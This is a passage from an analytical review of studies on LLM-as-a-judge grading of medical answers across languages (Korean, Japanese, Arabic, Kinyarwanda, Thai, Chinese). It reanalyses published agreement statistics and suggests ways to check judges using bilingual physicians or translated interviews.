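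A model may also have knowledge that it uses in one language but not in another. *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap (2026)* examined this in Mistral Small 3.2, which answered 57.8% of exam questions correctly in English and 50.8% in the original Arabic. On questions the model got wrong only in Arabic, the correct answer became more likely in the middle layers, then less likely before the output. Replacing the model's internal state at a single layer with the state from the English version of the question recovered more than 80% of the loss.

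The model failed in Arabic on 29.6% of the questions it had answered correctly in English, but this figure overstates the problem. Those questions make up about 17% of the set, and the published percentages imply that the model answered another 10% correctly only in Arabic. Much of the mismatch is therefore probably inconsistency or guessing. The remaining difference could still affect a judge, which might identify a drug as dangerous in pregnancy when tested in English yet miss the error in an Arabic consultation. Translating the consultation into English before grading might help, as translating the questions did for Mistral, but it could also hide awkward or confusing Arabic from the judge.

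### A test of grading in Korean

To learn whether exam scores predict how well models grade in another language, researchers need exam scores and grading results for the same models. Son, Ko and colleagues (2024) had both for 19 models in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, though not in medicine. They wrote 90 questions, mainly about Korean culture, and collected answers from 31 models. Fifteen people, five of them from the research team, graded the answers from 1 to 5 using a rubric and a reference answer. The resulting dataset, KUDGE, has 2,506 answers with two grades each. The team left out answers on which the two graders differed by more than a point, which probably made the AI judges' task easier.

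The judges graded single answers and also chose the better answer in 818 pairs. The next table shows how well two other tests predicted the judges' accuracy. KMMLU has Korean multiple-choice questions in many subjects, and RewardBench tests grading in English. The correlations are square roots of the published R² values.

| Test | Correlation with grading single Korean answers | Correlation with choosing between Korean answers |
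|---|---|---|
| KMMLU | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| RewardBench | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Some of the best evidence in favour of exam scores comes from Korean. Among judges with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, those that did better on a Korean exam were clearly better at grading in Korean. But the English grading test predicted Korean grading even better, especially for pairs. Someone choosing a judge for Korean could therefore learn more from its English grading than from its Korean exam score.

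Son and colleagues argue that English evaluation skills often matter more than proficiency in the language itself. In their regression, RewardBench still predicts Korean grading after the effect of model size is removed, but a combined measure of Korean ability doesn't. However, the published statistics are consistent with a regression on only eight models, and neither version of the regression is statistically significant as a whole (p is about 0.2). The comparison also somewhat favors RewardBench because it tests grading, and a grading test in any language should predict Korean grading better than a test of something else.

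Models with nearly equal exam scores could also differ widely as judges. Llama 3.1 70B scored 51.9% on KMMLU and Qwen1.5 72B scored 51.3%. When they graded single answers, Llama matched the human score 51.6% of the time and Qwen only 15.3%, which is worse than random guessing. RewardBench was no better at separating the strongest candidates. It ranked four models trained specifically to score answers in exactly the reverse of their order on Korean pairs.

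Other results from the study show that language affects how judges perform. Four large judges picked the correct answer to school and college science questions 78% of the time in English and 71% in Korean, although the questions were almost all the same. Judges also disagreed with people more than usual when a Korean answer contained stray foreign characters or sentences. A judge might not mark down a chatbot that suddenly switched to Chinese, though a Korean patient would notice.

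The judges were worst at noticing false statements. One person inserted errors into 54 good answers, and three others confirmed the errors. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now superseded, each pointed out only nine. They caught most of those that changed a whole paragraph, but GPT-4o caught only one of the 34 that changed a word or so, and Claude caught none. In medicine, an error that small could mean a tenfold overdose, or a measles vaccine given within 72 days instead of 72 hours.

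When the judges saw the original answer beside the altered one, GPT-4o identified 26 of the errors and Claude identified 32. This suggests that they had some of the knowledge they needed but didn't check every statement against it. GPT-4o made up a difference between the answers in another 13 cases, and Claude did so in another 16. Son and colleagues didn't repeat this test in English, so the failures may have more to do with how the judges read than with Korean.

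### Japanese answers and an American rubric

A judge can know local medicine and still grade badly because the rubric comes from another country. In *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025) translated the 5,000 HealthBench conversations into Japanese. GPT-4.1 wrote replies in Japanese and graded them against the original English criteria. Its replies scored 0.446, compared with 0.479 in English.

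In one conversation, a person newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes asks what to eat. GPT-4.1 recommended lean meat, fish, tofu and natto (fermented soybeans), which fits the usual Japanese diet. GPT-4.1 also acted as the judge and marked a criterion as not met because the reply didn't recommend eating more protein to feel full and left out foods such as cottage cheese and Greek yogurt. Another criterion accepts short unsupervised use of clobetasol, a strong steroid that requires a prescription in Japan. A judge with a perfect score on the Japanese licensing exam would make the same mistakes if it followed these criteria.

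The fall in score doesn't measure how often this happens. The English figure comes from the original HealthBench study, and Hisada and colleagues kept negative scores, which they say the original study cut off at zero. That difference could explain part of the fall. The score for following instructions dropped from 0.631 to 0.395, while the score for accuracy dropped only from 0.604 to 0.536, which suggests that the replies had more problems with form than with medical content.

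Hisada and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash classify which parts of HealthBench would work in Japan. They report that 39.1% of the criteria apply directly, but their counts total 5,000, which is the number of conversations, while HealthBench has more than 48,000 criteria. Gemini therefore seems to have labelled each conversation's criteria as a set. If one unsuitable criterion was enough to label the whole set, far more than 39.1% of individual criteria may apply. No Japanese physician checked these labels or the grades, so the study shows that foreign rubrics can mislead a judge but not how well GPT-4.1 grades in Japanese.

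### Five judges and six Rwandan clinicians

The most direct comparison of a well-resourced and a poorly resourced language comes from Rwanda. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) used questions that community health workers had written in Kinyarwanda, with answers from clinicians and several models. Six general practitioners from a district hospital graded 416 answers in English and 108 in Kinyarwanda, scoring them from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria. Five judge models graded the same answers.

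The judges differed in strictness. On a criterion where clinicians give a 4 or 5 half the time, the published odds ratios imply that GPT-5 would do so about 25% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 85%. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the clinicians overall, but it matched their average scores on only four of the eleven criteria. GPT-5 and Gemini were both among the strongest models of 2025, and an exam could not have shown that GPT-5 would be stricter than clinicians and Gemini more lenient.

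The clinicians were also a fairly weak standard. Agreement between pairs of clinicians averaged 0.32 on weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, even though they had discussed any scores that differed by more than a point. Agreement averaged 0.22 between a judge and a clinician, and 0.53 between two judges. The clinicians also favoured answers written by other clinicians more strongly than any judge favoured answers from its own model family.

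Moving to Kinyarwanda changed the average distance between the judges' scores and the clinicians' scores as follows:

| Judge | Change in distance (points) | Direction in Kinyarwanda |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | +0.24 | More lenient |
| GPT-5 | +0.12 | Harsher |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.10 (uncertain) | More lenient |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | +0.05 | Harsher |
| GPT-OSS | −0.13 | Harsher |

Li and colleagues take a decline like this between English and Kinyarwanda as a sign that judges are fragile across languages. MedGemma, the only medical model, declined the most, which fits the large drop in medical models' exam scores in poorly resourced languages. But GPT-OSS improved, perhaps for reasons unrelated to how well it reads Kinyarwanda. It was too lenient in English, so becoming harsher brought its average closer to the clinicians' average. A judge that understood very little Kinyarwanda and marked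 everything down could have improved in the same way.

These figures compare average scores, so they can't show whether a judge still recognised which Kinyarwanda answers were good. The answers also differed between the two languages. According to *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, which describes how the clinicians' grades were collected, some answers graded in English were machine translations from Kinyarwanda, and some graded in Kinyarwanda were machine translations from English. Part of each change in score may therefore come from the answers or their translation.

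Even so, the choice of judge seems to have mattered more than the language. GPT-5 was more than 0.2 points too harsh on eight of the eleven criteria, and Gemini was more than 0.2 points too lenient on eight. At least five criteria must belong to both groups, and on those the two judges were more than 0.4 points apart. The largest change between languages for any judge was 0.24 points.

### Agreement that doesn't follow the language

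*HealMed* also compared its judge with medical experts. For each language, the experts and the judge scored 45 answers from 1 to 5. They agreed most in Thai, even though the researchers class it as a lower-resource language and Chinese and Japanese as higher-resource ones.

| Language | Experts' average | Judge's average | Scores within one point | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 3.84 | 3.85 | 95.6% | 0.77 |
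| Chinese | 4.36 | 3.92 | 88.9% | 0.56 |
| Japanese | 4.68 | 3.93 | 64.4% | 0.11 |

The judge's average score was almost the same in all three languages, while the experts' average varied by 0.84 points. The Japanese experts may have graded more generously, or the Japanese answers may have been better than the judge's scores indicated. Different experts presumably graded each language, so the results can't distinguish between these explanations.

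Generosity alone probably can't account for the Japanese result, though. The usual concordance coefficient is

concordance = 2rs₁s₂ / (s₁² + s₂² + d²)

where r is the correlation between the two sets of scores, s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations and d is the difference between their averages. If both standard deviations were 0.5 and the judge ranked the answers exactly as the experts did, a difference of 0.76 points would still leave a concordance of 0.46. A value of 0.11 suggests that the judge and the Japanese experts also disagreed about which answers were better. With only 45 answers, which came from 15 questions, that disagreement could be peculiar to the sample.

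The team did not check the judge in Swahili or Zulu. The judge scored 47% of the Swahili answers and 60% of the Zulu answers below 3, compared with 10% of the English answers. The exam results make it likely that the answers really were worse, but the judge may also be less accurate in these languages, and nobody knows how much of the difference that explains.

### High agreement on narrow tasks

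An AI judge can agree very closely with human graders in two languages when it is given the correct facts. Du, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, tested models that help a doctor by looking up a patient's records and questioning the patient. Each of the 324 sessions has four turns and exists in English and Chinese. The judge, GPT-5.4 mini, received the model's answer, the correct data from the record and a list of specific criteria. It agreed with human graders on 95.37% of 3,864 criteria, and on more than 91% in each language.

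If the judge and the graders each passed about 70% of the criteria, roughly the average score of the model whose answers they graded, kappa would be about 0.89. The same judge reached only 0.62 against physicians on short German answers in MedQADE. German is well resourced too, so language is unlikely to explain the difference. Many of the criteria in the bilingual study concern whether a value matches the record, which leaves less room for disagreement. The human graders in that study were trained annotators rather than physicians, and all the answers in the check came from one model, GLM-5. Belmadani and colleagues found that, in French, a judge's agreement with experts varied substantially with the model that wrote the answers.

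Even with a judge this accurate, it is hard to compare a chatbot's performance in two languages. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 62.1% in English and 68.0% in Chinese. Du and colleagues found that it sometimes looked up the records in Chinese but not in English, so at least part of the gap is real. But a judge that was slightly stricter in English would also widen the gap, and you couldn't tell from an overall agreement figure.

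In the Arabic study, a good result on a narrow task lent credibility to a judge on a broader one. GPT-5.2's grades on 100 short answers to exam questions correlated with human labels at 0.978. The team cited this result when it used GPT-5.2 to grade the last reply in conversations of three to eight turns, in standard Arabic and in Emirati, Jordanian, Moroccan and Egyptian dialects. Three physicians wrote the underlying cases and clinicians wrote the reference replies, but the reported check of the judge covers only the short answers.

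Grading the last reply against a reference is more like marking a short answer than assessing a whole interview, so GPT-5.2 may well have done it accurately. However, the researchers read some of the replies and found that they were short and often mixed languages. GPT-5.2 had passed many of them. It had been told to check the main clinical point, not the quality of the conversation. A patient who speaks only Moroccan Arabic might have failed the same replies.

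### Who supplied the human grades

The high and low agreement figures in these studies come from very different people:

| Study | Language | Source of the human grades |
|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | Korean | 15 annotators, including five of the researchers |
| Hisada and colleagues | Japanese | None |
| Williams and colleagues | English and Kinyarwanda | Six Rwandan general practitioners |
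| *HealMed* | Thai, Chinese and Japanese | Medical experts |
| Du and colleagues | English and Chinese | Trained annotators |
| *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* | Arabic | Human labels on 100 short answers |

The two studies in which medical professionals graded full answers found much weaker agreement than the two that report figures above 95% or 0.95. Physicians may be harder to agree with, but they also had a harder task, because they judged qualities such as safety and completeness while the annotators in the other two studies mostly checked answers against known facts. None of the six studies compares a judge with physicians on whole patient interviews in a language other than English.

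Translated questions may also not reflect how patients write. *Health-Pariksha (2024)* avoided this problem by using 750 questions that people had asked a health chatbot in Indian English and four Indian languages, with answers that doctors had verified. A Korean team could do something similar with real interviews from a service such as VDoc.

The cleanest way to measure the effect of language would be to have bilingual physicians grade the same interviews in both languages, and then compare each judge's verdicts with theirs. A cheaper test, with no physician grading, would be to translate a few hundred Korean interviews into English, have a bilingual person check the translations, and count how often a judge's verdict changes. If a judge passes an interview in Korean but fails the English version for not asking about numbness, at least one of the verdicts is wrong. A judge whose verdicts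 often changed would be a poor choice however well it had scored on the exam, though one whose verdicts never changed could still be wrong in both languages.
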